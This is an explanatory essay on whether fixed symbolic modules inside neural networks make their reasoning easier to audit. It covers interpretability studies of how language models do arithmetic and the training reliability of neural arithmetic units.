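# Do fixed symbolic modules inside neural networks make their reasoning easier to audit?

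## What a fixed module is and what an audit has to establish

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input into an output through a long series of simple arithmetic steps. Training sets most of the numbers that control those steps, so nobody writes out how the network gets from a question to an answer. Some networks run part of their computation through a fixed module, which is a component that people wrote and that training doesn't change, such as a calculator, a program interpreter or a layer of logical rules. Designers add fixed modules partly for accuracy and partly in the hope that the network will be easier to audit. Auditing a network means checking, from its internals and records, which computation produced an answer and whether it is the one that someone claims.

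### Why a trained network is hard to read

A network consists of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, computes weighted sums of them, and applies a simple nonlinear function to each sum, commonly one that replaces negative values with zero. In the notation of *Math for AI safety* (2026), a layer is the map x ↦ σ(Wx + b), where x is the incoming list, W and b hold the weights, and σ is the nonlinear function. The weights don't change after training, but the activations, which are the numbers passing through the network, change with every input. A neuron is one position in a layer's list. A language model is a network that takes in text as tokens (words, parts of words, short runs of digits), turns each token into a list of activations, and outputs a probability for every token that could come next.

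Training usually starts from random weights. The procedure runs the network on examples and computes a loss, a single number that measures how wrong the outputs were. It then calculates how steeply the loss would rise or fall if each weight changed slightly. These slopes make up the gradient. The procedure adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats these steps until the loss stops improving much.

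Nothing in the training loop rewards a layout that people can follow. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn." Looking at single neurons is of limited help, because many of them respond strongly to several concepts that seem unrelated to a human reader. One proposed reason is superposition, which *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) defines as a network representing more features than it has dimensions. For instance, five features can share a plane if their directions point to the corners of a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions are then 72 degrees apart, so measuring one feature also picks up about 31% of its neighbour (the cosine of 72 degrees). Someone searching a language model's activations for the number 324 should therefore not expect to find it stored in a single slot.

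### The five parts

Suppose a user asks a language model with a built-in multiplier, "What is 324 times 87?" The correct answer is 28,188.

The model's early layers turn the question into activations that represent the two numbers and the word "times" in some form across many neurons. A learned input mapping converts these activations into the operands 324 and 87 and a choice of operation, which the multiplier takes as input. The multiplier, which is the fixed module, returns 28,188. The output mapping, usually learned too, converts this result back into activations, which further layers use to produce the tokens of the answer. Designers also choose the bend σ in every layer, and training does not change that either, but a fixed module differs because it carries out an operation someone can name and check.

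A selector determines when the module runs. The model needs one because users also type things like "Flight 324 leaves from gate 87", which should not set off a multiplication. The fifth part, which designers may not have planned, is a bypass, meaning any route by which the network can reach an answer without using the module's result. A pretrained language model has billions of weights and was trained on a good deal of arithmetic, so its ordinary layers might produce 28,188, or something close to it, while the multiplier's output goes unused. *IGC* (Dietz and Klakow, 2025) builds a calculator into a language model using nearly this design, with the end of the user's message as the signal to run it.

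### Four questions for an audit

Someone who wants to know whether the multiplier really produced the answer has four things to find out.

1. Does the module compute what it should? For the example: does it return 28,188 for 324 and 87, and the right product for every other pair it accepts?
2. Do its inputs mean what their labels say? Is the value in the slot marked "first operand" really the 324 in the user's question?
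3. Does its result determine the answer? If the auditor overwrote 28,188 with 30,000 inside the network, would the model print 30,000?
4. Can the network reach the answer another way? If the auditor blanked out the multiplier's result, would 28,188 still appear?

Checking the module's arithmetic is the easy part of an audit. An engineer could remove the multiplier and test it on a million pairs of numbers. The results would be the same whichever network it came from, so they cannot show where its operands come from in this network or where its result goes.

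If the input mapping handed over the operands 162 and 174, the multiplier would correctly return 28,188 and the user would get the right answer. Errors like that would show up over many questions. But if the mapping always swapped the two operands, the answers would not reveal the fault until someone connected the same mapping to subtraction. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "reasoning shortcut" for a wrong match between symbols and things that still yields correct answers.

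How the designers trained the input mapping matters a lot for an audit. A calculator that works on whole digits provides no gradient for training, because a small change to a weight leaves the digits unchanged until one of them jumps. Dietz and Klakow therefore supplied the correct operands as a separate training target. When designers supply only final answers, training does not penalise a mislabelled operand that still leads to the right answer.

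A fixed module can compute the right result and the model can still give the wrong answer. In *A CPU Inside an LLM*, Sah (2026) wrote exact arithmetic circuits into the weights of a pretrained model, IBM's Granite 4.2 3B. An early version emitted its results one digit per token, although Granite normally handles digits in groups of up to three. On 60 school-level word problems, accuracy fell from 68% to 37%, with 19 new failures and no new successes. In 18 of the 19, the circuit's output was exactly right, but the surrounding model took the separate digits for decimals, split the number up, or lost track of the problem after a sequence it rarely encountered. An audit that checked only the circuit would have passed this version. A later version that emitted digits in Granite's usual groups removed the problem.

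A module's result may also never be used, so an auditor learns little from seeing that the module exists and runs. In *Real Computation or Merely Naming?*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) traced 25 modules with names such as "causal reasoning" and "theory of mind" in one software system built around a language model. In 18 of them, the computed value never reached any output. Another module computed seven intermediate results, then called the language model without reading any of them. These were ordinary software modules around a model, not components inside a network, and the count comes from a single code repository, so it can't be used to estimate how common the fault is.

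The bypass needs its own check, because a correct answer is weak evidence that the module produced it. Before adding anything, Sah tested the two host models (the pretrained models that would receive the circuits) on 1,200 addition, subtraction and multiplication problems. Granite got about 16% right and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 4B about 47%. A successful overwrite doesn't rule out a bypass either. A model that prints 30,000 when the auditor plants 30,000 is using the module on that question, but it may still do the arithmetic itself whenever the selector stays off. Barez and colleagues point out that researchers can find a real causal pathway and miss others that contribute to the same behaviour, and that behavioural tests can confirm that a capability is present but not that it is absent. The absence of any other route is therefore probably the hardest of the four to establish.

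### How much the designers fix

Designs differ in how many of the five parts the designers fix in advance. Neural arithmetic units are among the least fixed. They are layers whose structure favours operations such as addition, but whose weights are still learned in training. They are fixed modules only in a weak sense, because an auditor has to check even whether the trained unit adds correctly.

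Logic layers fix more, because people supply the rules. In a driving example from Marconato and colleagues, the rule is that the car must stop if, and only if, there is a pedestrian or a red light. A trained network looks at the dashcam image and supplies the concepts, for instance a probability of 0.9 for "red light". Designs that sound alike can differ in when they apply the rule. Some apply it every time the system runs. Others, such as the Semantic Loss, use it only during training, as a penalty for inconsistent outputs, and then let the network predict on its own, which leaves an auditor no fixed module to inspect.

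An exact calculator fixes the whole operation and leaves the mappings on either side to training. Compiled weights, which are computed from a program or circuit instead of learned, fix the most. *LM2 Compiling a Language Model into Another Model Weights* (2026) lists processors and a file system that people have compiled into small Qwen models. Sah's circuits include the parts that recognise the operands, hold back when the text is not a supported sum, and emit the digits, so the designer fixes the input mapping, the selector and much of the output mapping. The host model around them is still learned. The 19 failures above came from this kind of module, which is a reason not to assume that a more fixed module is easier to audit.

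### Faithful and plausible accounts

An audit produces an account of how the network reached its answer, which can be judged on its plausibility and its faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define plausibility as how convincing an interpretation is to humans, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. An interpretation can have either quality without the other. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when a judge relies on both a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and its explanation for that prediction.

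Fixed modules readily produce plausible accounts. A log entry of "324 × 87 = 28,188" beside a printed answer of 28,188 looks like a complete explanation, and the arithmetic is true whatever else the model did. Finding out whether the entry is a faithful explanation requires a check that it could fail. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) centres its argument on this condition. The paper also points to earlier work on explanation methods whose output stays the same after someone randomises the model's weights, which means they explain nothing about the model. Similarly, if an auditor scrambled every weight downstream of the multiplier, the log would still read 324 × 87 = 28,188 while the printed answer turned to noise. The entry faithfully records the module's own step but carries no information about how that step led to the answer.

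Faithfulness is a matter of degree, since an explanation can be exact about one part of a computation and wrong about the next. Researchers cannot observe faithfulness directly in ordinary networks, so they rely on proxies. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), these proxies rest on different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions across tasks and models. A fixed module removes the need for a proxy at one step, but the learned parts on either side of it still need one.

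### Whether the difficulty shrinks or moves

The argument for fixed parts is that they leave less to explain. Dietz and Klakow call their calculator highly interpretable because the numbers and the operator are explicit and because one can measure how strongly the result affects later tokens. Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, say that systems combining learned parts with explicit rules can typically count as interpretable by design if the reasoning is not too complex and the symbols mean the same thing in both parts. A person can then trace which symbols led to a prediction and correct a wrong one. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) cautions that rules extracted from a finished network often approximate its decisions and may not match the computation it uses. If a rule is instead built in and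 runs every time, the auditor at least knows that the network executed it.

Sceptics accept nearly all of this but hold that the difficulty has moved into the learned parts. Marra and colleagues themselves say that explanations from the explicit part are faithful to the symbolic computation but do not explain how the neural part produced its symbols. *Generative Interpretability via Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Models* (2026) favours such designs and treats their proof steps as checkpoints that people can audit, but it also concedes that the neural scoring inside each step stays opaque in its main example.

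The two positions disagree mainly about how much of the original difficulty of auditing came from the step that the module replaced, which varies with the task. In long multiplication, the procedure is a large part of what an auditor would otherwise have to reconstruct from the weights, while copying 324 and 87 out of a short question is simple by comparison. A multiplier therefore seems likely to save the auditor substantial work, provided the network uses it. In the driving example, the rule fits on one line, and the hard part is recognising a pedestrian in a dashcam image, which a trained network still does.

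## How trained networks do arithmetic when nothing is built in

Researchers have been trying for several years to work out from the weights of trained networks how they do arithmetic, mostly using sums of small whole numbers. They now know a good deal about how networks represent numbers and which neurons matter, but much less about how networks combine two numbers into an answer.

The networks discussed here are transformers, the design behind most language models. A transformer alternates between attention layers, which copy information from one token's position to another, and feed-forward layers, which process each position separately. To test an explanation of how a transformer works, researchers overwrite some of its activations with those from a run on a different question (patching) or switch neurons off (ablation). They then check whether the answer changes as the explanation predicts.

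### Numbers as positions on circles

Six hours after eight o'clock is two o'clock, or 8 + 6 = 2 (mod 12), where "mod 12" means keeping only the remainder after division by 12. A network can compute this by rotation. Each hour is 30 degrees, so 8 is at 240 degrees and 6 is at 180 degrees. The angles add to 420 degrees, which is a full turn plus 60 degrees, the position of 2.

The network holds each number as a pair of coordinates, the cosine and sine of its angle. That makes 8 the point (−0.5, −0.87) and 6 the point (−1, 0). Two identities from school trigonometry give the coordinates of the sum:

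cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b = (−0.5)(−1) − (−0.87)(0) = 0.5

sin(a + b) = sin a cos b + cos a sin b = (−0.87)(−1) + (−0.5)(0) = 0.87

The point (0.5, 0.87) lies at 60 degrees. The network then scores each possible answer by the cosine of the angle between that answer's position and this point, so 2 scores 1 and its neighbours 1 and 3 score 0.87. Neel Nanda and colleagues found this procedure in a small transformer trained only on such sums, and *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) named it the Clock.

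Ordinary addition does not wrap around at 12, and language models do it using several circles at once. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a plain-language account from an interpretability company, gives the example of 17, which is at 1 on a circle of 2, 2 on a circle of 5, 7 on a circle of 10 and 17 on a circle of 100. To add 6 and 8, the network adds them on each circle. It gets 0 on the circle of 2, 4 on the circle of 5, 4 on the circle of 10 and a position near 14 on the circle of 100, which together identify 14. The circle of 100 can't reliably identify the answer alone because consecutive numbers are only 3.6 degrees apart on it, whereas on the circle of 2, 17 is directly opposite 16 and 18.

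This way of representing numbers is common. In *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025) trained a probe, a small separate model that reads a value from the activations. A probe that assumed wave-like patterns recovered the numbers from 0 to 999 almost perfectly in nearly all the models they tried, which came from three families and had between 1 and 72 billion weights. A number's position in an expression also seems recoverable. In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) replaced a language model's own representations with ones computed from an explicit formula that pairs each symbol with its role, so that 4 − 7 differs from 7 − 4. This barely changed the model's behaviour on arithmetic and other tasks. The operands are therefore probably the easiest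 part of learned arithmetic to read, and some built-in calculators rely on this because they take their operands from a model's activations.

### How much of addition the circles explain

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, looked for the Clock in three general language models: GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They tested all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The models got 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% of these right, respectively. They described each number by a straight line plus circles with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100, a shape they call a generalised helix, and replaced GPT-J's real activations with this nine-term description. At the best layer, patching in the real activations raised the correct answer's score by 8.34 points, compared with 7.21 for the helix and 3.09 for a polynomial description.

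Kantamneni and Tegmark then traced the sum through GPT-J's 28 layers. A few attention heads (the separate units in an attention layer), mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy both numbers to the last token. Feed-forward layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer. About 1% of the model's neurons were enough to complete 80% of the prompts. When they replaced the inputs to these neurons with values from their own formulas, the model kept roughly 75% of the performance it had with the real values.

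That is a good result for a model whose weights nobody designed, but it doesn't explain the addition itself. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the network uses the trigonometric identities above, but could not isolate that computation. The helix for the sum also had a weaker effect in Llama than in the other two models. The helix for the operand did worse than a generic statistical summary of the activations on integer division and on multiplication by 1.5, so other structure may be involved in those tasks.

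In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, the full paper behind Goodfire's account, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) came closer to identifying the calculation itself in Llama 3.1 8B. When they asked questions like "what month is six months after August?", the model treated August as 8, computed 6 + 8 = 14 with the machinery it uses for ordinary sums, and converted 14 to February in later layers. Earlier work had shown that the model arranges the months in a circle, so an auditor might well guess that it rotates August by six places instead.

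The evidence comes from patching experiments by Feucht and colleagues, who searched for a small set of directions in the activations such that swapping only those directions between two prompts changes the answer as predicted. When they moved the relevant activations from a question about months into an addition prompt, the model printed the expected sum, or that sum plus 100, in over 60% of cases, and it never printed a month. Patching also showed where some mistakes arose. For questions the model got wrong, such as which month is twenty months after October, 63% of interventions showed that it had computed the right sum (here 30) but failed to convert it to a month.

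The addition takes place largely in the feed-forward part of layer 18, and mostly in just 28 neurons, about 0.2% of that layer's total. Switching them off cut accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the layer's other feed-forward neurons left it at 86%. The 28 neurons fall into groups, one for each circle, and the outputs within a group add up to an arrow that points to the right position. Some neurons multiply a signal from one number by a signal from the other. On questions about hours, for instance, one neuron multiplies a signal that appears when the starting hour is a multiple of five by a signal that appears when the number of hours to add leaves remainder 1 on division by five. The Clock needs this multiplication, which Kantamneni and Tegmark had been unable to find in GPT-J.

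The 86% measures how well these neurons account for one layer while every other layer runs as usual, not how much of the whole computation researchers understand. Most of the lost accuracy came from sums of two large numbers, which suggests that some neurons are missing from the set. Feucht and colleagues also had to enlarge the circles to about ten times their natural size to steer the model to a chosen answer, which is why Goodfire calls its account "compelling, but incomplete". The team did not analyse how the model converts 14 to February, and they make no claim about other models.

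### Separate digits and many small rules

In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) found a different division of labour in Llama 3, where separate groups of neurons seem to produce the hundreds, tens and units of an answer, even though the model reads a number like 347 as a single token. They identified the neurons whose activity best tracked the addition for each digit, then swapped that activity between prompts. In their example, the model is working on 347 + 231 = 578 and receives the activity of the units neurons from 261 + 512 = 773. It answers 573, keeping the first two digits of 578 and taking only the last from 773.

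The swap often failed to produce the intended answer. In Llama 3 8B, it worked for 51% of additions with the units neurons, 33% with the tens and 68.5% with the hundreds. In Llama 3 70B, the rates for addition and subtraction ranged from 7.5% to 33.5%. The groups are also large, together containing about 60% of the feed-forward neurons in each layer studied in the 8B model. The main tests avoided carrying. When Baeumel and colleagues swapped in a units digit that should have carried a 1, the tens digit mostly stayed the same, so some other part of the network must handle carries. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) reports that activations during longer sums cluster by answer digit and, within each cluster, by the incoming carry, so the carry can be read from the activations, at least in that setting.

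In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) argued that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics" rather than a single procedure. They studied all four basic operations in four models, with most of the detail on Llama 3 8B. When a model computes 226 − 68, one neuron responds to subtractions whose answer lies between 150 and 180 and raises the score of every number in that range. Other neurons respond to an even first operand or to a particular remainder. Each adds a little to the score of 158, and together they make it the highest.

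The account explains much of the model's behaviour. When the researchers replaced activations outside the parts of the network they had identified with averages, the correct answer kept 96% of its relative score. Each operation needed only about 200 neurons in each of 16 layers, or 3,200 in total, and an automatic procedure matched 91% of these to at least one rule. Switching off all the neurons for one type of rule lowered accuracy on the sums it applied to by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%. However, these tests used only problems that the model had answered correctly, and the researchers chose the categories of rules themselves. The account explains errors less well, because problems the model got wrong had more matching neurons on average than those it got right, and the neurons' combined push towards the correct answer was only slightly smaller.

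Later work supports much of this picture. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) found that three Llama 3 models use a shared core of such neurons across bare sums, word problems and Python code. When a model solved a problem in one format but failed it in another, copying these neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one fixed more than 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction. An auditor who finds the neurons in one format would therefore not have to start again for another.

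The circles, digits and heuristics may also be partly different descriptions of the same neurons. For Nikankin and colleagues, a neuron that responds whenever the answer leaves remainder 4 when divided by 5 is a heuristic. Baeumel and colleagues would suspect that it is part of the units group, and Feucht and colleagues would assign it to the circle of 5. In a small, informal check, Baeumel and colleagues found a neuron that responds to answers from 900 to 999 in the hundreds group and one that responds to even answers in the units group, as their interpretation predicts.

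Researchers still dispute whether the neurons combine into a procedure that holds for every input. An auditor who has verified such a procedure can predict the model's answers to sums that nobody has tested, whereas a collection of rules with gaps has to be checked separately for each range of inputs. For the small sums in these experiments, the neurons in each group jointly compute a remainder, so the circles seem to be more than a loose collection of rules. Multiplication looks less systematic. In *Language Models are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2024) trained two models to multiply numbers of three to five digits. Accuracy exceeded 95% on the first and last digits of the answers but dropped to about 10% in the middle. The last digit of 324 × 87 follows from 4 × 7 = 28 alone, while a middle digit depends on several products and their carries. Deng and colleagues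 conclude that the models had learned shortcuts from a few input digits to one output digit instead of the method of multiplication.

### One task, several algorithms

Zhong and colleagues showed in 2023 that two networks can learn the same task perfectly but compute it differently. They trained small transformers on addition mod 59. Networks with ordinary attention mostly learned the Clock procedure. When the researchers fixed the attention so that it gave every position equal weight, the networks learned a different procedure, which they called the Pizza.

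The Pizza starts from the same circle but takes the midpoint of the two numbers instead of rotating. For 8 and 6 on the circle of 12, the midpoint is (−0.75, −0.43), at an angle of 210 degrees. All pairs that add up to 2 have midpoints on the same line through the centre, at 30 or 210 degrees, so the line identifies the answer. Doubling either angle gives 60 degrees, the position of 2. The Pizza requires only absolute values, which simple layers compute easily, whereas the Clock has to multiply one number's coordinates by the other's.

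The Pizza method can't add two numbers that are opposite each other on the circle, because their midpoint is always the centre. For example, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. To get around this, the networks used several circles with the numbers in different orders. A Pizza network got 32.8% of sums right with one circle and 91.4% with three.

An auditor could easily have mistaken the Pizza for the Clock. For individual circles in a Pizza network, the Clock's formula explained about 75% of the variation in the output scores, and the Pizza's formula explained 99%. An auditor who tested only the Clock's formula might have accepted 75% as a decent fit. Gradually changing the strength of attention or the width of the layers moved networks from one procedure to the other, and some networks seemed to mix the two. Many used neither procedure. Among one-layer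 networks that reached perfect accuracy on held-out sums, only 34% arranged the numbers in circles by the researchers' strict measure, and the share was between 6% and 12% among networks with two to four layers. Zhong and colleagues left the rest for future study.

Kantamneni and Tegmark cite a 2024 analysis by Chun Hei Yip and colleagues, which found that the simple layers in Pizza networks double the angle by a form of numerical integration. Gavin McCracken and colleagues argue, in a 2025 paper cited in *Beyond the Readout* (2026), that a universal abstract algorithm underlies modular addition. Even if they are right, an auditor would still need to work out which concrete version a network had learned, because the versions fail on different inputs.

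### How often models get it right without tools

Small models are still unreliable at multiplication. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) tested five open models on 16,991 problems, ranging from single-digit multiplication to three-digit by four-digit, and allowed them only to fill in the answer. Llama-3.2-3B got 25% right, Gemma 4 E2B 29%, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B 50%, Qwen3.5-2B 56% and Qwen3.5-0.8B 61%. On three-digit by three-digit problems, Qwen3.5-2B got 26.5% right. These figures are a poor guide to the largest models. Bolton and colleagues note that commercial models have improved at arithmetic and often use a tool for larger calculations, though they still make mistakes.

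Addition is much easier. Kadlčík and colleagues tested sums of two numbers below 500 and measured error rates of 22% for OLMo 2 1B, 0.24% for Llama 3 8B and zero for Phi 4.

The wrong products are rarely random. Qwen3.5-2B missed by only 1.1% on average, so its answers were usually about the right size. When it got the tens digit wrong, the wrong digit had the same parity as the correct one 92.7% of the time, compared with 44.4% by chance. That would make sense if the model tracks parity on a separate circle, as Llama 3.1 8B does in addition, but Bolton and colleagues studied only the outputs and leave the internal test to future work. They also applied an existing theory in which addition errors come from noise near the point where a column carries, but it fitted two-digit products worse than a flat line did.

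### What this costs an auditor

Twelve researchers worked on Feucht and colleagues' study, whose main result concerns 28 neurons in one layer of one model for one operation. According to Goodfire, the team would not have found the mechanism without earlier discoveries about circular number representations. Kadlčík and colleagues, who mainly studied how models represent numbers and trained no language models, estimate that repeating their work would take several hundred GPU hours. Kantamneni and Tegmark judged that patching each of GPT-J's more than 440,000 neurons would take too much computation, so they used a gradient-based approximation. They had chosen GPT-J for its simpler layers even though Llama was far more accurate, but someone auditing a particular model can't switch to a simpler one.

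Some of this effort carries over to the next model. The circles are a good first guess, and researchers who know to look for them can build better probes. But the guess can fail even when a model adds accurately. OLMo 2 32B gets only 0.05% of additions wrong, yet it is the one model in the study by Kadlčík and colleagues whose representations of numbers do not clearly follow the wave-like pattern, and their probe does poorly on it. The smaller OLMo 2 models do follow the pattern. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that periodic number features appear across language models, but that whether they are cleanly separable, and so easier to read, depends on the training data, architecture, optimiser and how the model splits numbers into tokens.

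The details carry over between models even less. Bolton and colleagues found the odd-even pattern strongly in Qwen3.5-2B, more weakly in the 0.8B version (69.5%) and not at all in the Llama and Gemma models. Gemma 2 9B writes one digit at a time, and Baeumel and colleagues found no units group in it when it produces the hundreds digit. Even within one model, results for one operation may not help much with another. Nikankin and colleagues found that roughly 45% of the important neurons for each operation were unique to it. In Llama 3 8B, the top 100 neurons for addition and subtraction overlapped by less than 20% at every digit position.

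None of these accounts is enough for an auditor to check 324 × 87 in a model without a multiplier. The circle studies explain sums of numbers up to about 100, Baeumel and colleagues leave out multiplication, and Nikankin and colleagues cover only products that fit in a single token, which for Llama 3 8B means at most 1,000.

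## Arithmetic units whose weights are meant to be readable

To find out how an ordinary network adds two numbers, an auditor has to run experiments. A neural arithmetic unit is a small layer whose weights are meant to show the operation directly. Designers fix only the formula that combines weights and inputs, and training chooses the weights, which determine the operation. If training goes well, the weights settle at values such as 1, −1 and 0, which mean "add this input", "subtract this input" and "ignore this input".

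Trask, Hill and colleagues (2018) introduced the first such unit in *Neural Arithmetic Logic Units*, mainly because networks handle numbers outside their training range badly. They trained small networks to return the number they were given, using numbers from −5 to 5, then tested them on numbers from −1,000 to 1,000. Networks with the common nonlinear function that replaces negative values with zero were off by 84 on average. Networks with several other nonlinear functions did hardly better than always answering 0, which would be off by 500 on average. Networks without a nonlinear function had almost no error.

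### Addition, multiplication and the gate between them

The simplest part of the Neural Arithmetic Logic Unit (NALU) is the accumulator, which computes weighted sums of its inputs, a = Wx, and applies no nonlinear function to them. Training does not set the weights W directly. It sets two unrestricted numbers for each weight, Ŵ and M̂, and the unit computes

W = tanh(Ŵ) ⊙ σ(M̂)

where ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. Here σ is the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, while tanh squeezes it into the range from −1 to 1. Both curves flatten out at their ends, so large values of Ŵ and M̂ give weights close to −1, 0 or 1. For instance, Ŵ = 3 and M̂ = 5 give 0.995 × 0.993 = 0.988, and changing M̂ to −5 gives 0.007.

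*A Primer for Neural Arithmetic Logic Modules* (Mistry, Farrahi and Hare, 2021) works through an example with inputs 2, 3 and 4 and weights 1, −1 and 0. The accumulator returns (1 × 2) + (−1 × 3) + (0 × 4) = −1, and the weights can be read as "first input minus second". An auditor can tell from these weights what the accumulator will output for any input.

Now suppose training stops at Ŵ = 1 and M̂ = 1.3 for the first input. Its weight is 0.76 × 0.79 = 0.6, and the output is 0.6 × 2 − 3 = −1.8. The auditor can still write down the formula, 0.6x₁ − x₂, but it doesn't match any operation the unit was meant to learn. The 0.6 might be a weight that was still moving toward 1 or toward 0, or it might be part of a longer calculation that later layers complete.

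For multiplication, the NALU uses logarithms, which turn products into sums:

m = exp(W log(|x| + ε))

The small constant ε keeps the formula from taking the logarithm of zero. With weights of 1 and 1 on the inputs 324 and 87, the logarithms add up to 5.781 + 4.466 = 10.247, and the exponential of that is 28,188. A weight of −1 divides by an input, and a weight of 0.5 takes its square root. The formula uses absolute values, which removes minus signs, so −324 × 87 also comes out as 28,188.

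A gate g = σ(Gx), with learned weights G, mixes the two results:

y = g ⊙ a + (1 − g) ⊙ m

Both paths share the same W. With weights of 1 and 1, the unit returns the sum, 411, when the gate is at 1 and the product, 28,188, when it is at 0. When the gate is at 0.5, it returns 14,299.5, which is neither. An auditor has to read the gate as well as the weights, and because the gate depends on the input, the operation can change from one question to the next.

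### Repairs to the formula

Madsen and Johansen (2020), in *Neural Arithmetic Units*, found that the NALU's weight construction provides little gradient signal at the start of training, because the expected gradient for M̂ is zero, and that it does not reliably produce weights of −1, 0 or 1. They proposed two separate units instead.

Their Neural Addition Unit (NAU) keeps the weighted sum but limits each weight to the range from −1 to 1 and adds a penalty to the loss:

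penalty = average of min(|W|, 1 − |W|)

The penalty is zero when every weight is −1, 0 or 1, and greatest at 0.5 and −0.5. A weight of 0.6 has a penalty of 0.4, which pushes it up towards 1, while a weight of 0.4 gets pushed down towards 0. Madsen and Johansen switch the penalty on only after a warm-up period, so that training can first bring each weight to the correct side of 0.5. If a weight is still on the wrong side by then, the penalty will tend to push it to an incorrect value that is still easy to read.

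The Neural Multiplication Unit (NMU) avoids logarithms and multiplies directly, with weights between 0 and 1:

m = ∏ (Wᵢxᵢ + 1 − Wᵢ)

In the NMU, an input with weight 1 enters the product unchanged, and an input with weight 0 is replaced by 1, so it has no effect. With inputs 2, 3 and 4 and weights 1, 1 and 0, the unit returns 2 × 3 × 1 = 6. If the first weight is 0.6 instead, it returns 1.6 × 3 × 1 = 4.8. Negative inputs keep their minus signs. Madsen and Johansen deliberately left out division because dividing by numbers near zero makes the output explode during training.

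Designers can stack these units to build longer formulas. *Rodent* (2019) uses such stacks to model differential equations. In one example, the multiplication weights select x₁ and x₁x₂, and the addition weights are 2 and 1. A short program can then print the whole network as 2x₁ + x₁x₂.

Daniel Schlör and colleagues kept all four operations in one unit, the improved NALU or iNALU, which Mistry and colleagues describe in detail. It gives addition and multiplication their own weights and restores the lost sign with an extra factor s:

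y = g · a + (1 − g) · m · s, where s = ∏ (sign(xᵢ)|Wᵢ| + 1 − |Wᵢ|)

The iNALU also penalises values of Ŵ and M̂ near zero, limits extreme values, and restarts training from new random weights when progress stalls. The most useful change for an auditor is probably that the gate no longer depends on the input. In the original NALU, reversing the sign of every input changes a gate value of g to 1 − g, so a unit that adds 2 and 2 would multiply −2 and −2. The iNALU's gate is a single learned number for each output, so an auditor has to read it only once.

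The Neural Power Unit (NPU) of Heim, Pevný and Šmídl (2020), in *Neural Power Units*, computes products of powers, so that a weight of 1 multiplies, −1 divides and 0.5 takes a square root. Its weights are complex numbers with a real part Wᵣ and an imaginary part Wᵢ:

y = exp(Wᵣ log r − πWᵢk) ⊙ cos(Wᵢ log r + πWᵣk)

In this formula, r holds the sizes of the inputs, with 1 in place of any input that a learned relevance gate treats as irrelevant. The list k marks the negative inputs, and the cosine restores their sign. For example, one negative input with weight 1 gives cos π = −1. Heim and colleagues say that the imaginary part helps training but makes the unit less transparent, so they also offer a simpler version without it, the RealNPU.

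These units allow any power, so a weight of 0.6 has a meaning, and an auditor can't treat a fractional weight as a sign of error. Heim and colleagues simulated an epidemic in which the infection rate depended on two quantities, each raised to the power 0.5. The best RealNPU learned the right structure, but with powers of 0.57 and 0.62. Someone who didn't know the answer would have no reason to suspect that 0.62 should have been 0.5. Most RealNPU runs on this task had trouble converging.

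### How often training finds the intended operation

Trask and colleagues reported almost no error for the NALU on addition, subtraction and multiplication, even with numbers well outside the training range. Results were much worse in later tests that used many random starting points.

Mistry and colleagues gave each unit the easiest possible task, with two inputs, one output and one operation to learn. They trained every unit 25 times from different random weights on each of nine ranges of numbers and tested it on numbers outside that range. For example, a unit trained on numbers from 1 to 2 was tested on numbers from 2 to 6. A run counted as a success if its error was below that of a nearly perfect solution whose weights are off by 0.00001. The table shows the percentage of successful runs averaged over the nine ranges, with the number of ranges on which all 25 runs succeeded in parentheses.

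| Unit | Addition | Subtraction | Multiplication | Division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NALU | 46% (0) | 14% (0) | 24% (0) | 0% (0) |
| iNALU | 100% (9) | 88% (7) | 66% (5) | 36% (3) |
| NAU | 100% (9) | 100% (9) | – | – |
| NMU | – | – | 94% (7) | – |
| NPU | – | – | 29% (1) | 23% (1) |
| RealNPU | – | – | 26% (1) | 38% (1) |

The averages hide large differences between ranges. The NALU learned addition in 80% of runs on numbers from 1 to 2 and in none on numbers from −2 to 2. The iNALU learned multiplication in every run on numbers from 1.1 to 1.2 but in only 4% of runs on numbers from 0.1 to 0.2. The NMU failed only on negative numbers, succeeding in 68% of runs between −1.2 and −1.1 and 80% between −2 and −1. No unit learned division reliably, and none learned it in any run on numbers from −2 to 2. Even a perfect score of 25 successes out of 25 is compatible with a true failure rate of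 up to 13%.

Extra inputs make the task harder. When Mistry and colleagues added eight irrelevant inputs, the NAU had failures on addition for numbers from 1.1 to 1.2 and from −1.2 to −1.1. A unit inside a language model would have to select its inputs from thousands of activations, and its designers would not control their range, so these success rates probably overstate how well it would work there.

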